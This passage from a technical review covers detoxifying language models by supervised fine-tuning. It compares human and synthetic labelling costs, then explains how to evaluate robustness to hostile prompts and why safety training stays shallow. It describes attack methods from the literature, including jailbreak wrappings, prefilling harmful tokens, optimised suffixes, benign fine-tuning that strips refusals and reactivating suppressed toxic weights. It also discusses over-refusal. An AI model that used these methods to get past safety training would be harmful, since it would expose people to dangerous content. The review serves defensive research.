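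For helpfulness, a budget of 1,000 dollars bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate dropped from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to 1,000 dollars, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

With budgets up to 1,000 dollars, models trained on human data won about as often as they had before training. At 13,000 dollars, human data overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never caught up with synthetic data, and small amounts made the models worse. Qwen won 41% of comparisons before training and 20% after training on 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 examples, costing 7,800 dollars, to return to its original win rate.

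Banerjee and colleagues divided 13,000 dollars between human and synthetic data in several ways and found that, on average, no mixture clearly beat the better of the two sources on its own. They spent 95% to 99% of the money on human data because synthetic examples are so cheap that they would otherwise far outnumber the human ones. For Llama on summarisation, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

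The study's main limitation as evidence about detoxification is that it tested helpfulness and summarisation, not harmlessness. Another is that a language model chose the winners, and it may share some preferences with the model that labelled the synthetic data. In a small check of 50 comparisons per task, the judging model agreed with each of two of the study's researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

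The result for harmlessness could differ because models seem to learn refusal from far fewer examples. In the studies of safety training described earlier, a few hundred to a few thousand were usually enough, whereas 769 human examples changed the models very little in the helpfulness experiment. At $1.30 each, 500 human examples cost $650 and 2,400 cost $3,120. Human data may therefore be competitive for refusals at a much lower budget, but an equal-budget experiment on harmful requests would have to confirm this.

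Synthetic data can at least teach some safe behaviour. In *SafeAgent*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to train agents, which are models that act through software tools. They had GPT-4o write 500 user instructions and simulate the tools until an agent did something unsafe. The agent then revised its action until an evaluating model accepted it as safe, and the researchers used the accepted actions for SFT. On 50 scenarios derived from an existing benchmark, the rate of safe actions rose from 20% to 58% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 36% to 78% for GLM4-9B. Many actions remained unsafe, and the researchers did not compare the synthetic data with human-labelled data.

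### Labels for hate speech

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compared human and model labels on a task closer to detoxification. Six crowdworkers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decided whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. A human label cost 8.3 cents and a model label about 0.1 cent. The researchers then trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled.

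The table gives results for two of the four classifiers, averaged over ten runs. Macro-F1 combines the share of flagged comments that were hostile with the share of hostile comments that the classifier flagged. It then averages this score with the equivalent score for harmless comments. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Source of labels | Number | Cost in dollars | Macro-F1, ModernGBERT | Macro-F1, german-bert |
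|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | 316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | 4.10 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | 28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

The larger set of model labels also gave better results than the human labels on the two classifiers not shown. The test labels came from people, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the human training labels. Qwen3.5, an open model, did about as well as people.

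The advantage depended partly on how the researchers asked the question. They first asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. GPT-5.2 labelled 7,847 of about 26,000 comments as hostile when given one combined question, compared with 5,651 when given the two-part version. People also had trouble with a combined question, and their agreement in a pilot was low (kappa = 0.175).

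These labels were used to train classifiers, not chat models. The equivalent step in detoxification is checking answers. A cheap and fairly accurate checker is useful for that, but its low price does not include the cost of writing the answers.

### The bill for a dataset like SafeEdit

The next table applies the published prices to the 4,050 items in SafeEdit's training set. The prices are for different tasks, so the totals indicate a range and can't be compared as quotes for the same job. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated the 36-cent price for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, and put labelling with a model on a researcher's own hardware at a quarter of a cent.

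| What the price covers | Price per item | 4,050 items |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference item, Banerjee and colleagues | 1.30 dollars | 5,265 dollars |
| Sentiment label from GPT-5.2 Pro | 36 cents | 1,458 dollars |
| One human hate-speech label, Hakimi and colleagues | 8.3 cents | 336 dollars |
| Synthetic helpfulness pair, Banerjee and colleagues | 1.02 cents | 41 dollars |
| One GPT-5.2 hate-speech label, Hakimi and colleagues | 0.1 cent | 4 dollars |

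The comparison between 5,265 dollars and 41 dollars leaves out most of the work of writing the harm policy, testing the prompts, building the software and checking the results. If the two experts who each judged 1,800 answers for SafeEdit's classifier took a minute per answer and earned 25 dollars an hour, their work alone would cost 1,500 dollars, more than 35 times the price of the synthetic items.

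Set-up costs matter most for small datasets, and safety datasets are often small. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) warns that preparing a model may take more time than it saves when there are fewer than about 1,000 lines to label. It recommends having people label about a quarter of the lines and models label the rest, and estimates that this would save 70% of the labour cost. This division assigns particular lines to people, whereas the mixtures that Banerjee and colleagues tested assigned them a share of the budget.

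Such estimates deserve checking. The lyrics study estimates that fully human labelling of 42,000 lines would cost 87,500 Australian dollars, with each annotator labelling 120 lines an hour and earning 25 Australian dollars an hour. That total is correct only if ten people each label every line. The study specifies three people per song, which would cost 26,250 Australian dollars.

Human annotation for SafeEdit could also cost much less than the number of items suggests, because the same questions recur with different text around them. If one safe answer works for every version of a question, people need to write only 270 answers, which would cost 351 dollars at 1.30 dollars each. A carefully written answer would probably cost more, but even at ten times the price the total would be about 3,500 dollars.

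Each change of policy adds to the cost. Relabelling all 4,050 items would cost 336 dollars at the human price for hate-speech labels, or about 1,000 dollars with three labels per item. A model could do it for about 4 dollars, so a developer could afford to revise the policy often. Replacing answers that no longer fit the policy would cost extra.

For a developer with a few thousand dollars, the price of labels is a weak objection to SFT. The objection is stronger when labelling requires experts, many languages or frequent human revision. Editing methods need even fewer examples, but at these prices they save only a modest amount on labels.

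### Pay and distress

The money in these estimates pays people to read threats, abuse and slurs. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers on one platform per set of conversations, at rates meant to equal at least California's minimum wage of 15 dollars an hour. On another platform they paid at least 20 dollars an hour. Dai and colleagues reported an average of 7.02 to 9.09 dollars an hour, about twice the local average or slightly more. Hakimi and colleagues paid 9 pounds an hour.

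The method of payment also affects the data. Some workers who earned a fixed amount per set reused one template for many attacks, which increased their earnings but made the data repetitive. Ganguli and colleagues paid the people who reviewed finished conversations for their time, following advice from content moderation professionals that quotas add stress.

Those reviewers also saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it. They shared a chat channel with the researchers, and after every ten tasks they could fill in a survey about their feelings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive", and several reviewers said they enjoyed the work. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it consists of 49 voluntary responses from 15 people who worked closely with the researchers, and anyone who found the material distressing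 could have stopped answering.

More recent work takes precautions to protect annotators but does little to measure their distress. Hakimi and colleagues warned their annotators about the content and let them stop at any time without penalty. They cite protecting workers as one reason to use models, but they rely on 2021 research for evidence of the psychological risk and did not measure distress among their own six annotators.

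Using models for most of the labelling exposes fewer people to disturbing text, but it may not make the remaining work easier. If a model handles the clear cases and sends reviewers whatever it flags or labels with low confidence, a higher proportion of what they read will be disturbing than before.

### What people still do, and why it matters

Leading developers use both people and models. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 partly on synthetic data, some of it from unreleased models, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, lists the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic requires the platforms that employ them to follow worker welfare standards.

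All three jobs consist of choosing, judging or attacking, and none involves writing safe answers. This suggests that models now do much of that writing, although the company does not say so. The card's section on crowd workers gives no quantities, and the training summary does not separate human from synthetic data, so people outside the company do not know how much safety data humans still write for Anthropic's models.

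The strongest reason to keep people involved in labelling is that a model repeats the same errors throughout a dataset. GPT-5.2's labels produced good classifiers on average, but it labelled 49 percentage points more of the comments about border control as hostile than people did. Hakimi and colleagues found this bias in every version they tried, with both models and both ways of prompting. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong, so sending only uncertain cases to a person would catch fewer of their mistakes. In harmless data, a similar bias could teach a chat model to refuse ordinary questions about a whole subject.

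A model's labels can agree with human labels on average and still be faulty on one topic. In *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, GPT-4o's ratings of harm severity matched the majority of human annotators 94% of the time. Each of the 35 annotators labelled only 20 samples, too few to reveal such a fault.

Synthetic data may also limit how much models can improve. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, human data kept improving the models as the budget grew, while the results from synthetic data levelled off. They suggest the synthetic results levelled off because one small model had written every example and one judge had labelled them all. Human data can also be poor, however. Training on one of their human datasets, which inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, made all three models worse at giving helpful answers.

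Human labels also leave open who decides what counts as harm. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let their workers judge. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and two-thirds of those who answered a survey had a degree, twice the national share. A small, unusually well-educated group therefore had a large say in what the resulting models treated as harmful.

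When a model does the labelling, whoever writes its instructions decides what the labels should be, and the model's training determines the labels in cases the instructions don't cover. Hakimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same guidelines as their human annotators, word for word, and it still labelled comments about border control differently. They could detect this only because people had labelled some of the same comments. Their entire human study, with 5,000 comments, cost 416 dollars.

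## Testing the fine-tuned model against hostile prompts

Detoxification has worked if the model answers harmful requests safely, however they are worded, and still helps with harmless ones. Testing this requires prompts not used in training, a reliable way to judge the answers, and a set of ordinary requests. When Wang and colleagues tested SFT on new prompts, they found that it had made both models much safer, but one still gave unsafe answers to almost three in ten adversarial prompts.

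### Defence success and defence generalisation

SafeEdit's basic measure is defence success, the share of the adversarial prompts used for an edit that the changed model answers safely. A tester joins each harmful question $q$ to a wrapping $a$, has the changed model $f$ answer the combined prompt, and has a classifier $C$ label the answer. Defence success is the number of answers labelled safe divided by the number of prompts, $N$:

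$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(q,a)} \mathbf{1}\{C(f([q,a])) = \text{safe}\}$$

The term after the summation sign is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for any other. A high score shows only that the edit worked on the prompts it used. Defence generalisation is the same share on other prompts, and SafeEdit has four forms of it:

| Form | Prompt | Question | Wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | $q$ | Same | None |
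| New wrapping | $[q, a']$ | Same | Different |
| New question | $[q', a]$ | Different | Same |
| Both new | $[q', a']$ | Different | Different |

SFT trains on thousands of prompts instead of one. Wang and colleagues reported its scores on bare questions and on prompts in which both parts were new. The bare questions were also new, because the test set did not overlap with the training data.

### Why the test needs new wrappings

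Wang and colleagues also tried a simple editing method that fine-tunes one layer of a model on a single adversarial prompt, made up of a question and the text surrounding it. When they tested new questions with the same surrounding text, the method raised LLaMA2-7B-Chat's share of safe answers from 47% to 97%. The share rose only from 22% to 47% when the question was the same but the surrounding text was new, and from 21% to 39% when both were new. Testing only with the original surrounding text would therefore have overstated the method's robustness.

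A likely reason is that the wrapping is easy to learn. Its wording stays the same while the questions change, so a model can lower its loss by refusing every prompt that contains that wording. SFT on SafeEdit could teach the same shortcut, since each of the 15 training wrappings occurs 270 times, always followed by a refusal.

Even when the test excludes wrappings used in training, SafeEdit scores probably overstate how well a model would resist a determined attacker. Of SafeEdit's 48 wrappings, 38 belong to the family that changes the apparent setting of the conversation, so most test wrappings probably resemble some of those in the training set. The wrappings are also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can revise a prompt after each refusal.

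### Why 1,350 prompts are not 1,350 trials

SafeEdit's standard test set combines 90 harmful questions with 15 hostile prompt templates. A model that answers a harmful question in one template will probably answer it in several others, so the results for that question are partly redundant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage, and recommends a margin of error that accounts for these groups of related questions.

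A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If each question appears in $m$ prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two prompts that share a question, then $n$ prompts are worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a model answers 70% of the 1,350 prompts safely. If the results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 2.4 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same question, the test would be as precise as one with about 260 independent prompts, and the margin would be 5.6 points. If every wrapping of a question always gave the same result, the test would be as precise as one with 90 independent prompts, and the margin would be 9.5 points.

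The prompts also share wrappings. In the extreme case where only the wrapping mattered, the test would amount to 15 trials, with a margin of error of about 23 points. Even that figure would be doubtful, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual way of calculating margins when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. Money for more prompts is better spent on new questions and new wrappings than on recombining the old ones.

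### How the fine-tuned models scored

Wang and colleagues built a separate test set, SafeEdit_test_ALL, to compare SFT fairly with other methods. The table shows the share of safe answers before and after SFT.

| Model | Prompts | Before SFT | After SFT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Bare questions | 84.44% | 91.85% | 7.41 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Adversarial | 47.41% | 70.74% | 23.33 |
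| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Bare questions | 50.37% | 92.59% | 42.22 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Adversarial | 45.55% | 82.47% | 36.92 |

Training on adversarial prompts also made the models safer against wrappings they had not seen. LLaMA2-7B-Chat improved most where it had been weakest, and the gap between bare and adversarial prompts shrank from 37 points to 21. A wrapped question was still much more likely than a plain one to draw a harmful answer from it.

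The gap between Mistral's results on plain and wrapped questions widened from 5 points to 10 after SFT. Before SFT, it gave unsafe answers to about half of the harmful questions, wrapped or not, so it had little safety training for a wrapping to bypass. SFT improved its refusals of plain questions slightly more than its refusals of wrapped ones.

These figures are not reliable to two decimal places. In another table for the same test set, Wang and colleagues give LLaMA2-7B-Chat's scores before training as 80.00% and 52.22%, without explaining the discrepancy. With that starting point, the gain on adversarial prompts would be 18.5 points instead of 23.3. They also report variation across three runs for their own editing method but not for SFT. The gains are still too large to dismiss, but a difference of a few points between two methods would mean little.

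### Requests in other languages

SafeEdit is in English, and safety training in English does not reliably carry over to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, found that safe behaviour learned in widely used languages often weakens in languages with little training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) notes that a model may refuse a request in one language but answer it harmfully when it is translated into another.

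*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training only on English refusals did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Refusals carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. The paper also recommends checking whether a model replies in the user's language, because the rate of successful attacks does not measure this.

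*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) scored harmful and harmless prompts separately in 23 languages, because a low refusal rate could simply mean that a model follows instructions poorly in a language. Refusals of harmful prompts fell in languages with fewer resources, yet the models' hidden states still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones well above chance. This suggests that the models failed to turn that distinction into refusals.

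*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a different explanation, which is that prompts in these languages connect only weakly to the patterns that safety training formed in English, though it describes its evidence as correlational. Whichever explanation is right, a developer has to test every language the model will be used in. Dong and colleagues translated 100 items, 60 of them from SafeEdit, into eight languages to test edited models, and a developer could test a fine-tuned model with the same items.

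### Harmless fine-tuning afterwards

Developers often fine-tune a model for a particular job after its safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that this can weaken refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Refusals weakened more for some categories of harm than for others, so testing only one category could miss the problem.

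The most relevant later experiment is by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, because they first made their models safe by SFT on harmful prompts paired with refusals. They used either 256 safety examples or about 10,000, and both sets reduced unsafe answers to 0% on a benchmark of plain harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples. With the smaller safety set, unsafe answers rose to 86% for Llama 3.1 and 72% for Qwen2.5. The larger set, about 40 times the size, gave only limited protection, with unsafe answers rising to 60% for Llama 3.1 and 68% for Qwen2.5.

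The Llama models also lost 14 to 16 points on a general knowledge exam, so a careful developer might have rejected them anyway. The Qwen models lost just 3 to 5 points, so a developer who checked only their general abilities could easily have released them without noticing that they no longer refused most of the prompts they used to refuse.

Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 harmless examples did less damage than full fine-tuning, raising the rate of unsafe answers to between 0.1% and 25%, depending on the model. With 5,000 examples, the range was 17% to 59%. Ten safety examples returned the rate to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. The benchmark consists of plain requests, so this result does not show whether resistance to adversarial prompts also returned.

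The damage fine-tuning does to safety varies from run to run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on everyday instructions, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In every combination, the model complied with substantially more unsafe requests than before. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests after training with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, because each token is picked partly at random.

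Fraser and colleagues also replaced the human-written answers in the training data with answers from the Llama model itself. Training on these did far less harm, so the unfamiliar content or style of the data seems to matter more than training itself. This fits the earlier finding by Xie and colleagues that a model's reasoning declined less when its safety answers were in its own words.

GPT-4o-mini was an exception, and became slightly safer when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They infer that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after training. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model has to supply the safeguards themselves. At a minimum, they have to repeat the safety tests after every round of training and keep some safety examples for repairing the model.

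### When the judge is wrong

A safety score depends on what the judge counts as unsafe, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes about defences in general. Fraser and colleagues give an example. When one of their models was asked for insults to use against a relative, it produced a mild complaint about the economy. The judge counted the request as fulfilled, although Perspective API gave the reply a toxicity score of only 0.04.

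Judges also make plain mistakes. To allow for them, a tester needs two figures: the judge's sensitivity (here, the share of safe answers it labels safe) and its specificity (the share of unsafe answers it labels unsafe). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate both from answers that people have also labelled. The tester can then correct the score:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{reported share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

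LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 70.74% on adversarial prompts after SFT, but this figure needs correcting for errors by SafeEdit's classifier. If the classifier recognises 98% of safe answers, the corrected score is 69% if it also catches 90% of unsafe ones, and 60% if it catches only 70%. The classifier's overall accuracy of 97% does not determine which score is closer to the truth.

The judge's error rates may also change once the model is fine-tuned. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that a judge is equally accurate for every model. This matters for SFT because SafeEdit's training answers all begin with an apology. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A judge with that weakness could pass an answer that apologises and then gives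 the harmful instructions.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance on answers to hostile prompts. This result covers only difficult cases, because the researchers had people label only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The same judges would score much better on a full set of answers.

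That probably explains why Dong and colleagues got such different results. Their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with human annotators on 95% to 98% of answers in English and Chinese. They checked every answer from one model, and many were presumably easy to classify. Neither study tested SafeEdit's classifier. It helps to have people read a sample of the answers, including some that the judge passed, and to ask the model for several answers to each prompt. Adding more automatic judges helps less, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases in which nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

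Some adversarial prompts make a model produce an empty answer. Wang and colleagues treat this as neutral, because an empty answer is not toxic but does not respond to the user's request. A percentage of safe answers has no neutral category, so the score depends on how the tester counts empty answers. For a model that gives 70 safe answers, 20 unsafe ones and 10 empty ones, the score is 80% if empty answers count as safe, 78% if they are left out and 70% if they count as failures. Reporting empty answers separately avoids this problem. The repetitive nonsense that Dong and colleagues found among the "safe" answers of edited models should also be reported separately.

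### Why ordinary requests belong in the test

Fraser and colleagues point out that even a perfect judge of safety would give the top score to a model that refuses everything. The table below uses invented figures for three models, with 100 prompts in each row.

| Test | Refuses everything | Obeys everything | Refuses selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare harmful questions answered safely | 100 | 0 | 92 |
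| Adversarial prompts answered safely | 100 | 0 | 72 |
| Harmless requests with alarming words, answered helpfully | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Ordinary requests answered helpfully | 0 | 100 | 96 |
| Average of the two safety tests | 100 | 0 | 82 |
| Average of all four tests | 50 | 50 | 85 |

The useless model scores 18 points higher than the selective one on safety alone, but when harmless requests count equally, it scores no better than a model that complies with every request. The four separate rows are more informative than the final average, because the developer of a children's tutor would weigh the errors differently from the developer of a tool for security researchers.

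Harmless requests with alarming words need a separate row because a model can handle ordinary requests well and still refuse these. XSTest and OR-Bench are public tests for this over-refusal. Wang and colleagues did not include such a test for SFT. Mistral did so badly on factual questions after SFT that some of its 82% on adversarial prompts may come from refusing almost anything. LLaMA2-7B-Chat kept its factual score, so its lower 71% is better evidence that SFT can teach a model to refuse selectively.

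## Why a fine-tuned model can still be made to comply, and what helps

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on adversarial prompts, LLaMA2-7B-Chat still gave unsafe answers to almost three in ten new ones. Researchers offer two explanations for such failures. The first, shallow safety alignment, is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. The second, the bypass explanation, is that training leaves harmful weights in place and an unfamiliar prompt can reactivate them. Both can be true, but they suggest different fixes.

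### How deep safety training goes

Refusals usually begin with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave chat models the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

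The researchers then started each answer from the base models, which had no safety training, with the opening words of a refusal. When answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot", Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma-7B's from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model's training text contains enough refusals for the model to continue one sensibly. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening words more likely.

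To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. They first collected harmful answers to the 330 instructions. For each position in an answer, they gave both models the instruction and the harmful text up to that point, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to every possible next token *w*. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

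$$D = \sum_{w} P_{\text{chat}}(w) \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(w)}{P_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

The divergence between the base model and the chat model is zero when they assign the same probabilities to the next word. Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.2 and the chat model gives it 0.95, the divergence is 1.34. Now suppose that, ten words into a harmful answer, only two words can come next. If the base model gives the more harmful one a probability of 0.90 and the chat model gives it 0.88, the divergence is 0.002.

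In both the Llama and the Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training. When the researchers started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time, so most of the effect came from the first five.

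The way developers collect training data helps to explain why safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Nobody writing safe answers by hand would start to give dangerous instructions and then refuse, so SFT doesn't teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning rarely teaches this either, because it scores answers that the model itself writes, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized for what it would have written after a different opening. Changing only the opening can also be enough to prevent a harmful answer, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. If the first probability is zero, the whole answer is impossible, even if every later probability stays at 1.

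Two later papers trace the pattern to the training process. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to a training signal that is concentrated on early tokens and fades at later ones, leaving some of the base model's preferences in place. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a fixed number of SFT or DPO training steps mainly changes predictions at early positions and leaves those at late positions close to the base model's.

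Qi and colleagues measured chat models that had been through their developers' full safety training, which typically combines SFT with preference-based methods, so the measurements do not isolate the effect of SFT. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that studies of selected models fit the idea of shallow alignment but do not show that such training changes only a model's style. Shallow alignment also explains why harmful content follows a compliant opening, but not why a model trained to refuse produces that opening when a request is put in an unfamiliar form.

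### Weights that training leaves in place

The bypass explanation offers a reason why a fine-tuned model can still be made to comply. Lee and colleagues developed it by examining the internals of GPT-2 medium before and after DPO. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input, to distinguish toxic online comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. The probe gave them a direction in the hidden state that represents toxicity, and they searched the model for value vectors that point the same way. Subtracting one of these vectors from the hidden state while the model generated text lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

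DPO barely changed these vectors. Each part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Tiny changes to many earlier weights added up to a consistent shift in the hidden state that reached the toxic vectors. The shifted hidden state matched the patterns for toxic text less closely, so the toxic vectors' activations fell.

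Lee and colleagues tested this account by trying to reverse DPO's effect. They enlarged seven of the stored patterns so that the shifted hidden state would activate the toxic vectors again. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, while the model predicted ordinary text just as well as before. This is good evidence that DPO had not removed the model's ability to write toxic text.

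SFT may not work the same way. The frozen copy in DPO discourages large changes, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why the adjustments were so small and widely spread. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such restraint, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on artificial tasks in which it made concentrated changes in the late layers.

Wang and colleagues examined SFT directly. They trained a similar probe for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and measured how closely it aligned with the value matrix of one layer, which they regarded as the toxic region. They also recorded the activations entering that matrix on SafeEdit's 1,350 test prompts. After both SFT and DPO, the matrix aligned with the probe about as closely as before, but the activations had shifted considerably. DINM, their editing method, changed the matrix slightly and left the activations unchanged. They inferred that SFT and DPO bypass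 the toxic region, which can still be reactivated.

Wang and colleagues measured the shift in activations in one model. They did not run an experiment like the one in which Lee and colleagues restored the toxicity, and they call the mechanism hypothetical. Their probe was trained on rude comments, so it may be poor at identifying the weights that help a model explain fraud. SFT had also destroyed most of the model's ability to answer factual questions, so the activations may have shifted because the model had changed in general rather than because it had learned to avoid one region.

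### How much the toxic neurons explain

A stored pattern and its value vector together make up a neuron. If DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons, then quietening only those neurons should have nearly the same effect as DPO. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four models. They took each original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to the average values those neurons had after DPO. They then calculated how much of DPO's effect this reproduced:

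$$\text{share} = \frac{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}$$

GPT-2 medium's average toxicity score was 0.545 in the original model, 0.465 with the toxic neurons patched and 0.210 after DPO, so those neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction from DPO. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues' explanation therefore worked best in GPT-2 medium, the model they had studied.

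Yang and colleagues found the rest of the effect spread thinly over the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all feed-forward neurons contributed less to toxicity, and the others contributed more. Some of the neurons that contributed less had value vectors pointing towards toxicity and became less active, while others had value vectors pointing away from it and became more active. Patching all the neurons that contributed less reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma. These results are less striking because the patch covered more than half the neurons, and the researchers had selected them for contributing less to toxicity after DPO.

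Yang and colleagues also ran a second test that did not depend on knowing what DPO had done. They took the 55% of neurons that pointed most clearly towards or away from toxicity and adjusted each one's activation by 1%. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO had in all four models, although the text matched real Wikipedia continuations somewhat less well.

These findings contradict the part of the bypass explanation that says DPO works mainly by steering around a few toxic neurons. They support the claim that the original weights stay almost intact, because the value vectors before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could expose them. A small set of toxic weights may therefore be the wrong target for model editing.

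Only part of this evidence concerns SFT, and much of it concerns rude language instead of harmful help:

| Source | Training method | Models | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Developers' own safety training | Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B chat models | Harmful requests |
| *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* | SFT and DPO | Mathematical proof | Harmful answers in general |
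| Lee and colleagues | DPO | GPT-2 medium | Offensive wording |
| Yang and colleagues | DPO | Four models, up to 8 billion weights | Offensive wording |
| Wang and colleagues | SFT and DPO | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Harmful requests, with a probe for offensive wording |

The evidence for shallow alignment is stronger for chat models that refuse requests, because the researchers observed the failure in such models and could produce it at will. The bypass explanation for SFT is based on one probe of one model.

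### Training on answers that recover

If the trouble is that models never practise changing course, developers can add the missing practice. Qi and colleagues built 256 recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal followed the instruction directly, as in ordinary SFT. In the other half, the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer came in between, and the model had to produce the refusal from there. The loss was:

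$$L = -0.2 \log P(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X, h_{\leq k}) - 0.8 \log P(Y_{\text{own}} \mid X_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Here $h_{\leq k}$ is the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer. The second part of the loss protects the model's other abilities, using ordinary instructions with answers the model wrote before this training.

The researchers applied this method to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already a safety-trained model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

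| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied settings for picking tokens, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

After training, attacks that began the answer with harmful tokens rarely worked, but these most resembled the training examples. Attacks using optimised text are a better test of robustness, and they still succeeded almost one time in five. None of these attacks wraps the request the way SafeEdit's attacks do, so these results can't be used to estimate how much recovery examples would help against SafeEdit's attacks.

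The training made the model only slightly less useful. On ordinary instructions, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training. That test does not measure over-refusal, which is a plausible side effect of teaching a model to stop partway through an answer and refuse.

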